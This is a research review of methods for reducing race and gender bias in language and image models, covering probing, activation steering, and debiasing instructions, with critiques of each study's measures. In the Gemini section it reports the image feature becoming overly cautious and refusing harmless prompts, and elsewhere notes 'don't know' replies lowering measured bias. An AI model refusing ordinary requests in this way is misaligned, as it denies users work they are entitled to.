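Even if a model does associate nurses with women, that isn't necessarily a fault. Most nurses are women, and a model that couldn't represent this fact would fail on questions about the workforce. The association becomes a fault when the model uses it where it is irrelevant, such as to choose a pronoun for a particular nurse. So to tell whether a correction has failed, a developer needs evidence about how the model uses the association, as well as whether it encodes it.

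Models can hold associations internally that don't appear in their answers. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) asked models to write workplace emails and job applications and sign them with a typically male or female name. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B could identify the gender of the name with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the text. The test of the text apparently used GPT-4, so the two results may not describe the same model.

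Names made no difference to the replies, but writing style, a less obvious cue, did. The researchers rewrote each request in two styles, one with features that earlier studies had found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?". Requests in that style got plainer, less formal replies, and the probe could identify the style 98.8% of the time. A correction aimed at names would have missed this effect. The style is only a proxy for gender, however, and a man who writes that way would get equally plain replies.

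Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that, in three language models, their probes worked best in the middle layers, but the activations that most affected the answer were in the last layer, 36% to 53% of the network's depth later. A high probe score in a middle layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the association will influence the output.

How much a remaining association matters depends on how people use the model. It may never matter if they use the model only for tasks its developer tested. It matters more if somebody trains a new last layer, as in the experiment with subsampled biographies, or if users bring tasks that the correction did not cover. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a remaining association with one such task, a bedtime story.

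Weaker encoding also doesn't guarantee fairer answers, as the scrubbed biographies show. *Aligned but Blind* even found that weaker representation of race was associated with more stereotyping.

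## Does steering a model away from a group attribute work better than steering it toward one?

Steering changes a model's internal activations directly, so it might seem to correct outputs more thoroughly than fine-tuning does. Most researchers who have tried it weaken the model's representation of a group so that it can't influence the output. A few strengthen that representation, on the theory that a model has to detect race before it can avoid stereotypes about it.

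### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. To find one for gender, a researcher can run the model on pairs of CVs that are identical except for a male or female name, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for women from the average for men. This cancels out whatever the CVs have in common, but anything else the names suggest, such as age or social class, can stay in the vector.

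Let $u$ be this direction, scaled to length one, and let $h$ be an activation. The table shows three ways of using $u$ on a man whose activation has a value of 5 along $u$ and a woman whose activation has a value of −1.

| Method | Formula | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | $h$ | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Subtracting 3 | $h - 3u$ | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Projecting out | $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
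| Moving to the midpoint | $h - (h \cdot u)\,u + 2u$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Subtraction shifts everyone's activations by the same amount, so a probe can read gender from them exactly as well as before. The shift can still change decisions, because later layers don't treat all values alike. Suppose a later step accepts anyone whose value is above zero and, without steering, accepts the man and rejects the woman. Subtracting 3 changes neither decision. Subtracting 6 makes the step reject both, so the two people get equal treatment even though their activations are as far apart as before.

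Projecting out the component along $u$ and moving it to the midpoint both remove the gap in that direction. Moving it to the midpoint usually disrupts the model less, because later layers may rarely receive a value of zero. To steer toward a group, a developer adds the vector or replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processes a text where the group is obvious.

All these methods need group labels, or texts that stand in for them, to build the vector. Subtraction and projection then apply the same operation to every input, so by the data-processing inequality they can't add information about the group.

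### Subtracting race from a prediction

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) steered TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They built each steering vector by comparing people's records with counterfactual versions in which their race was different. In one kind of counterfactual, only race changed, while in the other, a language model also changed any features it judged to depend on race.

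One task was to estimate the risk of a urinary tract infection in children under two. The other used COMPAS, a set of court records from Florida, to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The researchers measured the effect of race as the average change in the predicted probability when they changed the race given in a record. The table shows how steering changed this effect and the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

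| Source of the vector | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race changed | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infections, only race changed | Reoffending | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, only race changed | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Reoffending, only race changed | Reoffending | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Infections, related features changed too | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
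| Infections, related features changed too | Reoffending | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, related features changed too | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |
| Reoffending, related features changed too | Reoffending | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, including all four in which the vector came from the other task. The exception was a COMPAS vector tested on COMPAS. Steering weakly with this vector reduced the effect slightly, but steering at the strength used for the table increased it by 16.5 points. Anderson and colleagues suspect the cause is features that correlate with race but stayed the same when only race changed. The number of earlier offences could be one such feature in these data.

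They take the transfer between tasks as a sign that the model represents race in much the same way for both. A simpler possibility is that strong steering could reduce the effect of race by moving predictions into a range where they respond less to everything. Steering adds the same vector to both versions of a record, so it doesn't change the difference between them at that layer. The layer also seems to have contributed little to the effect, because disabling it reduced the effect by only 1.6%. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

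The reductions came mainly from what the researchers call the direct effect of race, as opposed to effects that pass through correlated features. But they calculate the direct effect as the part that bypasses the steered layer, so it can't show whether the model relied less on proxies.

### One push for many occupations

A fixed push has another weakness when a model's bias differs from case to case. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, which was the doctor. For each occupation, they calculated the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that went against it. Their main measure, per-occupation bias, averages the absolute values of these differences.

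Ignoring the signs matters because signed differences can cancel out. If a model always picks the man when asked about doctors and nurses, its answers match the stereotype about doctors but contradict the one about nurses, so the signed differences average to zero even though gender decides every answer.

A standard steering method, contrastive activation addition, produced a milder version of this problem. It adds a vector built from stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples. In Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the overall lean toward stereotypes from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised per-occupation bias from 26.5% to 30.9%. The vector probably pushed some occupations past balance.

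Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) learns its correction through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The correction is

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

where $a$ rescales each number in the activation, $b$ shifts it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because of the rescaling, the size of the change depends on the input. In training, an answer earns −1 if it matches the model's more common choice for that occupation (stereotyped or counter-stereotyped) and +1 otherwise. The model therefore does best by choosing both equally often. Other terms in the training objective limit the number of units it changes and keep its outputs close to the original model's.

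Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with a per-occupation bias of 25.8%. Contrastive activation addition raised it to 28.5%, and another standard method to 29.3%. DSO reduced it to 15.4% at low strength, with almost no loss of accuracy on pictures where the two people had different occupations. At full strength, bias fell to 8.7%, but accuracy on those pictures dropped from 96.5% to 80.0%. DSO reduced Gemma 3 12B's bias from 26.5% to 15.0% with no loss of accuracy.

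Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested how text-only models decide whom a pronoun refers to. Steering reduced Qwen2.5-3B's bias from 60.4% to 5.9%, while its accuracy on sentences with a clear answer apparently rose from 88.5% to 99.7%. But the model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of those sentences, up from 13.6%, so the accuracy figure must exclude these replies. If they are counted as failures, the model answered about 76% of the clear questions correctly before steering and 54% after. "Don't know" replies can also lower the measured bias, just as refusals can.

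DSO balances the model's choices between men and women. It isn't designed to hide gender, so the model may still represent which people are men and which are women.

### Removing race from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen CVs that were identical except for signs of race or gender. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt warned against bias. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' explanations of their decisions sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias.

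To correct this, the researchers found directions for race and gender at every layer, using a separate set of short invented scenarios. They first tried projecting the directions out, but this left some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers. They then moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups instead, which reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

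The midpoint method doesn't require anyone to know which group the model favours. It also worked when a CV gave no name but listed membership of an alumni network. The models treated graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, differently from graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Race directions from the invented scenarios significantly reduced this difference, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, not only to the colleges' prestige.

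The correction probably leaves race detectable in the model's representation. Karvonen and Marks divide the difference between the group averages on each number by that number's standard deviation, and use the result as a direction. If the averages differ by 4 on one number and 2 on another, and the standard deviations are 4 and 1, the direction is (1, 2). Moving everyone to the midpoint along it leaves averages that still differ by 2.4 on the first number and −1.2 on the second. A linear probe could use this difference, since linear guardedness requires equal averages on every number. The interview gap can therefore almost disappear while race stays in the representation.

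Other attempts to remove race have transferred less well. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, and Llama hired 60% more Asian than white applicants.

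The researchers searched for the part of the activations that carried race by swapping it between applicants:

$$h_t' = P^{\perp} h_t + P\,h_s$$

Here $P\,h_s$ is the part they copy from applicant $s$, and $P^{\perp} h_t$ is everything else about applicant $t$. They trained $P$ to make this swap change decisions the way exchanging the two names would. After training, the swap gave the same decision as actually exchanging the names 74% to 85% of the time. To correct the models, they replaced each applicant's values in the part selected by $P$ with the average over many applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57% and Llama's bias in admissions by 32%.

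A correction found on an admissions task also worked for hiring in Gemma, but it could fail when Nguyen and Tan changed the format of the admissions prompt or stated an applicant's race outright. Corrections transferred even less well in Llama. They conclude that models may represent race differently even when a task changes only slightly.

Their method may also have captured more than race. The part they swapped took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and training selected it for its effect on decisions in one format, so it could easily include details of that format. Karvonen and Marks used single directions, which transferred from invented scenarios to real CVs. But they also used larger models and edited every layer, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

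### Effects on other groups

A correction for one group can affect others, because a model's directions for gender, race and religion may overlap. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four corrections on ten language models. Each run targeted one kind of bias (race, gender, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds. Two of the corrections projected out a direction built from pairs such as "He is" and "She is". One did this near the end of the model, and the other did it in the last five layers.

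The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with three continuations: one stereotyped, one counter-stereotyped and one irrelevant. The overall score is

$$\text{score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

where $L$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and $S$ is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A perfect model has an $L$ of 100 and an $S$ of 50.

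The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests. Corrections aimed at race lowered the score for race by 1.70 on average and the score for profession by 3.20.

But a lower score doesn't always mean more stereotyping. A model with an $L$ of 90 and an $S$ of 60 scores 72. If steering reduces $L$ to 80 and leaves $S$ unchanged, the score falls to 64, although the model is no more stereotyped than before. Chand and colleagues also plot the stereotype scores by themselves, and in many runs the targeted bias fell while other biases rose. The figures for religion are less reliable than the rest because they come from only 78 examples.

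Projecting out a direction usually failed even on its target. It reduced the preference for stereotypes in 35% of runs when applied near the end of the model and in 42.5% when applied to the last five layers. A change with no systematic effect would reduce it about half the time. The study is good evidence that late projection is unreliable, but it can't show how much successful steering would harm other groups.

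### Pointing a model away from a person

Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, studied a different kind of steering, in which a text prompt such as "the red car" directs the attention of an image model, SteerViT, to the matching part of a picture. They tested whether a user could make the model ignore someone's race or gender by directing its attention elsewhere. They trained linear probes on the model's representations of single faces from seven racial groups.

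| Prompt | Gender probe | Race probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 60.6% |
| "The face" | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| "The wall" | 78.0% | 43.2% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 52.9% | 19.0% |

Directing attention to the wall made race and gender harder to read, but accuracy stayed far above chance for both. Distraction therefore didn't erase either attribute. The test didn't remove a race or gender direction, so it doesn't show whether a targeted edit could erase them.

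Steering also created stereotypes that the underlying image model's attention didn't show. Given pictures of four women of different races and the prompt "the man", SteerViT picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time, versus 21.6% with steering off. Among people of four races, it picked the Black person 9.2 points more often for words about crime than for words about jobs. Both effects grew with the strength of the steering. The prompts named no race, and words such as "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in SteerViT's training captions.

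### Making a model notice race

Sun and colleagues made the opposite correction in *Aligned but Blind*. They first asked Llama 3 70B about the same stereotype in two ways. In the explicit version, they asked how far it agreed that black was related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit version, they asked it to write "black" or "white" after each word, using each colour once. Including similar prompts about guilt and pleasant or unpleasant adjectives, they used 9,232 prompts.

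Alignment reduced agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, the rate of matching "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

To find out why, the researchers studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Their score is the increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase in the probability of "race". It was −0.022 before alignment, which is close to neutral, and 0.188 after. Telling the aligned model to treat the words purely as colours gave almost the same score, 0.189. Names such as DeShawn and Jake gave −0.345, so the aligned model could represent race when the context made it clear.

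Sun and colleagues propose that the model's safeguards against racial bias respond only when it represents race. To test this, they recorded its activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them for the activations of the same words in the implicit prompts. On average, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. It fell from 90% to 57.5% for weapons, from 100% to 75% for negative adjectives, and from 100% to 82.5% for guilt. Replacing activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, perhaps because the model has determined the meaning of the words by then. Each result comes from 40 prompts, so the comparison between layers is rough.

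Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" received answers about race, and implicit bias fell to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked equally well (42.3%), while training only the last 12 reduced it to 58.7%. Early-layer training also cut agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. After late-layer training, the model made positive remarks without answering the question in 17.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% after early-layer training.

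The starting figure of 61.1% complicates the explanation because it shows that the 8B model was openly biased before the intervention. It therefore lacked the gap between explicit and implicit answers that the researchers set out to explain in the 70B model. Its activations in explicit prompts leaned toward neither race nor colour (0.005), so the safeguards may not have responded there either. But the experiments don't directly show the safeguards operating in either model.

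### Colours or people?

The implicit task may measure what a model associates with colours rather than with people. Many English phrases that have nothing to do with race use black for guilt and white for innocence, and many guns are black. A model that treated the task as a puzzle about colours could give all the supposedly biased answers.

Two results support this objection. When the prompt told the aligned 70B model to consider the words purely as colours, it gave the "biased" answer 93.6% of the time, about as often as without that instruction (91.4%). When names replaced the colour words, the figure was 38.5%, which is below 50% and means the model gave the negative word to the typically white name more often than to the typically Black one.

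Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm, since somebody who sees "black" next to "guilty" may not care which sense of the word the model used. But how people could interpret an output doesn't establish that the model has a stereotyped association. There is fairly strong evidence that alignment made the model treat ambiguous words as colours, but the evidence that it strengthened a link between Black people and guilt is weak, and the results for names suggest the opposite.

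The injection experiment has the same ambiguity. If the colours accounted for most of the score, changing the subject from colours to people would lower it even without any safeguards. The remaining 71.2% could reflect a racial stereotype, or the injection may have only partly changed how the model read the words.

The names result doesn't show that the model treats people fairly either, because race can still affect the decisions of a model that does well on word matching. Nguyen and Tan found that names alone changed who got a job or a university place, though they tested other models.

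### Two different failures

None of these studies compared steering away with steering toward on the same model and task, and their figures measure different things. The 12-point gap in interview rates measures how differently a model treats applicants, while the 97.3% measures how often words match. Still, the results suggest that each approach suits a different kind of failure.

In the hiring experiments, the models recognised race, and it influenced their decisions where it was irrelevant. Weakening that influence was the right correction, and making race more prominent could have widened the gap. In the implicit prompts, the aligned model apparently didn't read "black" and "white" as referring to people, so there was little racial information to remove. Projecting out a race direction there might change nothing, or might make the model more likely to read the words as colours.

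The case for steering toward a group-linked feature is clearer with dialect, because the output should depend on the dialect of the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all gave higher probabilities to Standard American English continuations, even when the text so far was in African American English. The researchers built a vector from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in the two dialects and added it at four layers. The steered models chose the matching dialect 18 to 24 points more often when continuing African American English text, while their choices for Standard English text changed by less than 3 points. Three native speakers judged the steered continuations a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and preferred the unsteered ones 9.8% of the time. They also flagged the steered text as exaggerated less often than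 the unsteered text.

A developer can test which failure is present before choosing a correction. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) project a group direction out of each activation, then add it back in varying amounts to see whether the decision changes. In simulated trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, this often showed that decisions depended on gender or race even when changing the words in the prompt suggested little or no bias. Their vectors deliberately include stereotyped traits and occupations as well as explicit mentions of a group, so a changed decision may partly reflect those associations. For the other failure, a developer can use the test by Sun and colleagues, which checks whether the model represents an ambiguous word as race.

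The two corrections can conflict in a model that does several jobs. Removing race might make it better at screening CVs fairly but worse at advising an employee on a complaint of racial discrimination. Azizi and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they projected gender and race directions out of SteerViT's text prompts. When asked to find "the woman", the model went from being right almost every time to less than 7% of the time, and pointed at men instead.

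They then retrained the steering layers on pictures of people who differed in only one attribute, such as race. They trained the model to spread its attention evenly when a prompt gave no visual reason to prefer anyone, and to decline prompts such as "the criminal". Although this correction relied on racial categories throughout training, the extra attention that crime words drew to Black people fell from 9.2 points to 1.4, and the model still responded to "the Black person". A version trained only to spread its attention evenly reduced the extra attention to about zero, but it became worse at finding "the Black person".

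## What happens when the correction is an instruction that names the groups?

An instruction needs no retraining or access to a model's activations, so anyone who can write a prompt can use one. Developers add identity terms to image requests, tell a model not to rely on stereotypes, or ask it to revise its own answer. Ganguli and colleagues tested such instructions in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). Wang and colleagues quote one of them, "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and cite the finding that larger models benefit more.

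An instruction that names the groups is usually fixed in advance, so the same few words have to work both for requests where the group should make no difference and for requests where it should.

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) starts from the image prompt "A CEO in an office" and adds a request for a single person, with diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch". A model that draws each picture separately has no information about the rest of the batch, so it can follow the instruction only by picking a gender and an ethnicity for each CEO, both of which the original prompt left open.

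### The Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known failure of this kind of correction came from Google. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to show white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

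Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the feature failed because the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range, and because the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

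The two faults are opposites. The system first varied people's race when the historical context had already determined it, and then wouldn't show a race that the user had named. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. Michigan Public (2024) described it as fine-tuning, but "tuning" could also mean that the app added identity terms to users' prompts. The episode is therefore good evidence about what happens when a diversity rule has no exceptions, but weaker evidence about instructions in particular.

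The only change Raghavan announced was to switch off images of people until Google had improved and tested the feature. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised employees structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to Michigan Public.

### How diversity instructions change historical groups

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions directly. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a group of people in a historical event, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and records which races or genders took part. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

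The researchers asked two image models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, to draw each group, with and without one of two diversity instructions. One instruction asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other asked the model to draw the scene as if anyone could have had the role, whatever their race or gender. A program found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial groups or two genders.

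Suppose everyone involved in an event was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes one of the seven groups and correctly leaves out four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It shows two groups too many, a surplus of 2/7, or 29%. The table gives the averages for race in DALL-E 3, with a range where the two instructions gave different results.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus of groups |
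|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 28.4–31.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 21.1–23.5% |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 60.9–66.1% | 22.0–26.3% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 14.4–15.0% |

The instructions raised the surplus from about 1.3 groups per picture to at least 2. Even without instructions, the surplus was surprisingly large, perhaps partly because the program that sorted the faces could easily mistake one group for another. The same program scored every prompt, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the surplus figures themselves. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%.

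The instructions made the pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all cases. It did not fall in the other cases where diversity increased, perhaps because the added groups were really there.

To reduce the error, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model received it. Prompting the language model to reason step by step helped with race but hardly with gender. For one instruction, accuracy on gender had dropped from 78.4% to 69.7%, and reasoning raised it only to 71.8%. In some cases, the language model correctly identified the participants as all men but still planned to change this because the instruction called for diversity, so the error didn't always come from missing facts.

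Passages from Wikipedia worked better, raising accuracy on gender to 79.3%. However, the researchers found these passages with the same search procedure they had used to label the cases, so the method drew on much the same material as the answer key. It would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly. All the cases are also historical, so the results don't show whether the added facts would make the outputs for a request like "a doctor" less diverse.

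The successful correction names groups more explicitly than the earlier correction it repairs. It specifies who was there instead of requesting general variety from the image model.

### When a model learns to say that groups are the same

Text models make a similar mistake when instructed to be unbiased. Wang and colleagues measured it with eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half.

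Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that their answers are matters of fact. They cover the religions of different countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law, and religious persecution as grounds for asylum. The other four are normative, and their answers depend on a value that the researchers state openly. One covers which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, on the view that assumptions matching a stereotype do more harm. The others cover offensive remarks, affirmative action at work, and cultural appropriation.

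The paper uses two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

The first measure, difference awareness, uses only questions where the groups differ. $A$ is how often the model picks the right group, $B$ is how often it picks the wrong one, and $C$ is how often it says they are the same. The second measure, contextual awareness, also uses questions where the groups are the same. $D$ and $E$ are how often the model wrongly picks one group or the other on those questions. Random guessing scores a third on both measures.

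Evaluating a model requires both scores because one can easily rise while the other falls. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 0.75 (600 of 800). If an instruction then makes the model distinguish groups less often, and the counts fall to 300 and 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.86 (300 of 350) but difference awareness halves to 0.30.

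The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

They then gave three of the larger models four debiasing instructions from earlier work, including the one from Ganguli and colleagues. In nearly every case, difference awareness got worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The exception was asylum, where the researchers suggest the instructions made models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups.

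Normative scores fell much more than descriptive ones, but the descriptive losses are the stronger evidence, because misstating who works in an occupation is an error whatever one's view of affirmative action. A normative score can fall because the model followed the prompt. One instruction includes the words "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", so a model that then declines to favour an underrepresented group for a job is complying, and some people would prefer that answer anyway.

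When Wang and colleagues gave models the opposite instruction, that fairness doesn't always mean equal treatment, difference awareness rose on the normative benchmarks. But contextual awareness generally fell, because the models also began to distinguish groups where they shouldn't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* later asked models to identify the relevant difference before answering, which is more promising because it lets the answer depend on the case.

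### Does an instruction change the pattern of bias?

An instruction might reduce a model's stereotyping without changing its pattern. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this on four models with sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model matched the pronoun to that occupation when the pronoun was male. If a model picks "physician" 80% of the time with "he" and 40% with "she", the bias for physicians is 40 points.

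They calculated the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, and the correlation between the 40 biases and those the same model showed when it continued the sentence without being asked a question. If an instruction halves every occupation's bias, the average size halves but the correlation stays at 1. If it reverses every bias, the average size stays the same and the correlation becomes −1. An ideal correction would bring the average size to zero, which would leave the correlation undefined.

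| Instruction | Llama 3 8B: size | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Llama 3 70B: size | Llama 3 70B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| General request to avoid bias | 25.8 | 0.96 | 11.8 | 0.94 |
| Answer again without bias | 29.6 | 0.97 | 10.6 | 0.95 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 0.69 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| "Most" people in each job are of the unexpected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 | 18.1 | −0.74 |
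| "All" people in each job are of the unexpected gender | 18.1 | −0.62 | 29.0 | −0.80 |

General requests and self-revision barely changed either number, and the correlation stayed at 0.92 or above in all four models. The placeholder method, which first replaces the terms in question with neutral ones and then asks again with the originals, cut the bias in Llama 3 8B by four-fifths. In Falcon 40B, it reduced the bias from 28.2 to 18.0, but accuracy on sentences with a clear answer fell from 92.8% to 77.1%.

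The last two rows come from prompts stating, for example, that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. These prompts turned the correlation negative in three of the four models. Sivakumar and colleagues count this as a reduction in the transfer of bias, and the bias did shrink in the smaller Llama. But in the larger Llama it tripled when the prompt used the word "all". The larger model's accuracy on sentences with a clear answer that fits the usual stereotype fell from 99.0% to 83.3%. The instruction replaced one stereotype with its opposite, and the model followed the new one even where the grammar contradicted it.

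The paper also reports correlations for other groups, such as 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in Llama 3 8B. We can learn little from the age figure because it compares only two classes, old and not old, over five repeated runs. The points form two clusters, so the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same class comes out higher both times.

Both measurements in this study use the model's outputs, so a high correlation shows that its answers follow the same pattern with and without the instruction. This fits the finding by Bouchouchi and colleagues that fine-tuning kept the order of professions. The correlation doesn't show where the pattern is inside the model.

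### Asking for a revision in steps

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) got much better results from self-revision in *Debias It Yourself*. They turned five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step instructions. The model answers first, then receives its own answer with one of these instructions, so each reply takes about twice as long. One instruction has the model check whether its answer relies on a stereotype, reflect on why that could be wrong, and replace the assumption. Another has it imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype.

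The table shows scores before and after revision. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet cover several kinds of bias, including race, gender and religion. They measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, so 50 is ideal. For the other three benchmarks, 0 is ideal. BBQ consists of questions about people from many groups, some with enough information to answer and some without. WinoBias and WinoGender test gender and occupation, and the table gives their scores as percentages.

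| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 65.2 → 45.8 | 66.1 → 48.2 | 63.5 → 47.7 |
| StereoSet | 58.3 → 45.1 | 60.0 → 46.8 | 57.6 → 47.7 |
| BBQ, too little information | 7.4 → 2.3 | 7.0 → 4.9 | 5.7 → 1.8 |
| BBQ, enough information | 3.0 → 0.7 | 0.4 → 2.4 | 0.9 → 0.6 |
| WinoBias | 27.7 → 12.0 | 14.4 → 5.8 | 7.7 → 1.3 |
| WinoGender | 19.2 → 15.8 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 6.7 → 1.3 |

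Most scores moved closer to the ideal, though four of the eighteen changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.3 70B got worse on BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer. On the first two tests, every model's score went past 50, ending in a slight preference for the sentence that contradicts the stereotype.

The obvious conflict with *Bias after Prompting* is over WinoBias, which both studies used, and it may be mostly due to their different starting points. The WinoBias score in the table is the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. Raj and colleagues reduced this gap from 27.7 points to 12.0. Sivakumar and colleagues also found a gap of 27.7 points when Llama 3 8B continued sentences without a question. Putting the task as a multiple-choice question reduced it to 6.9, and asking the model to answer again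 raised it to 9.4. The models and prompts differ slightly, but any prompt that makes the model treat the sentence as a problem to solve may produce part of the gain from revision.

The 2026 study did not report correlations, so the remaining biases could still follow the original pattern. Raj and colleagues also acknowledge they can't tell whether revision changes how a model processes social cues or only makes its answers score better.

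In their test of free writing, Llama 3.1 8B continued sentences about people from different groups, and a classifier judged whether each result was negative about the person. Revision cut the share of negative texts from 20.9% to 13.1% for prompts about how much others respect someone, but raised it from 0.5% to 7.5% for prompts about someone's occupation. Perhaps the revised texts mentioned stereotypes to reject them, and the classifier counted that as negative. If so, the instruction introduced stereotypes into texts that had contained few.

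### Mentioning, conditioning and stereotyping

These experiments are easier to understand if we separate three things a model can do with a group. It mentions the group if its output contains a word for that group. It conditions on the group if changing the group would change its output. It stereotypes the group if that change comes from an association the facts of the case don't support.

| Case | Mentions the group | Conditions on it | Stereotypes it |
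|---|---|---|---|
| A model draws every "nurse" as a woman | No | No group given | Yes |
| A model receives the race of each applicant and an instruction to ignore it, and obeys | Yes | No | No |
| A shop must accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap | Yes | Yes | No |
| A prompt states that all drummers are women, and the model misreads "he" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows why removing group words from a prompt isn't enough, and the second shows why adding them isn't necessarily harmful. Sivakumar and colleagues found that general instructions mentioning gender equality barely raised or lowered the bias. The effect depended on whether the wording told the model how to treat the specific case.

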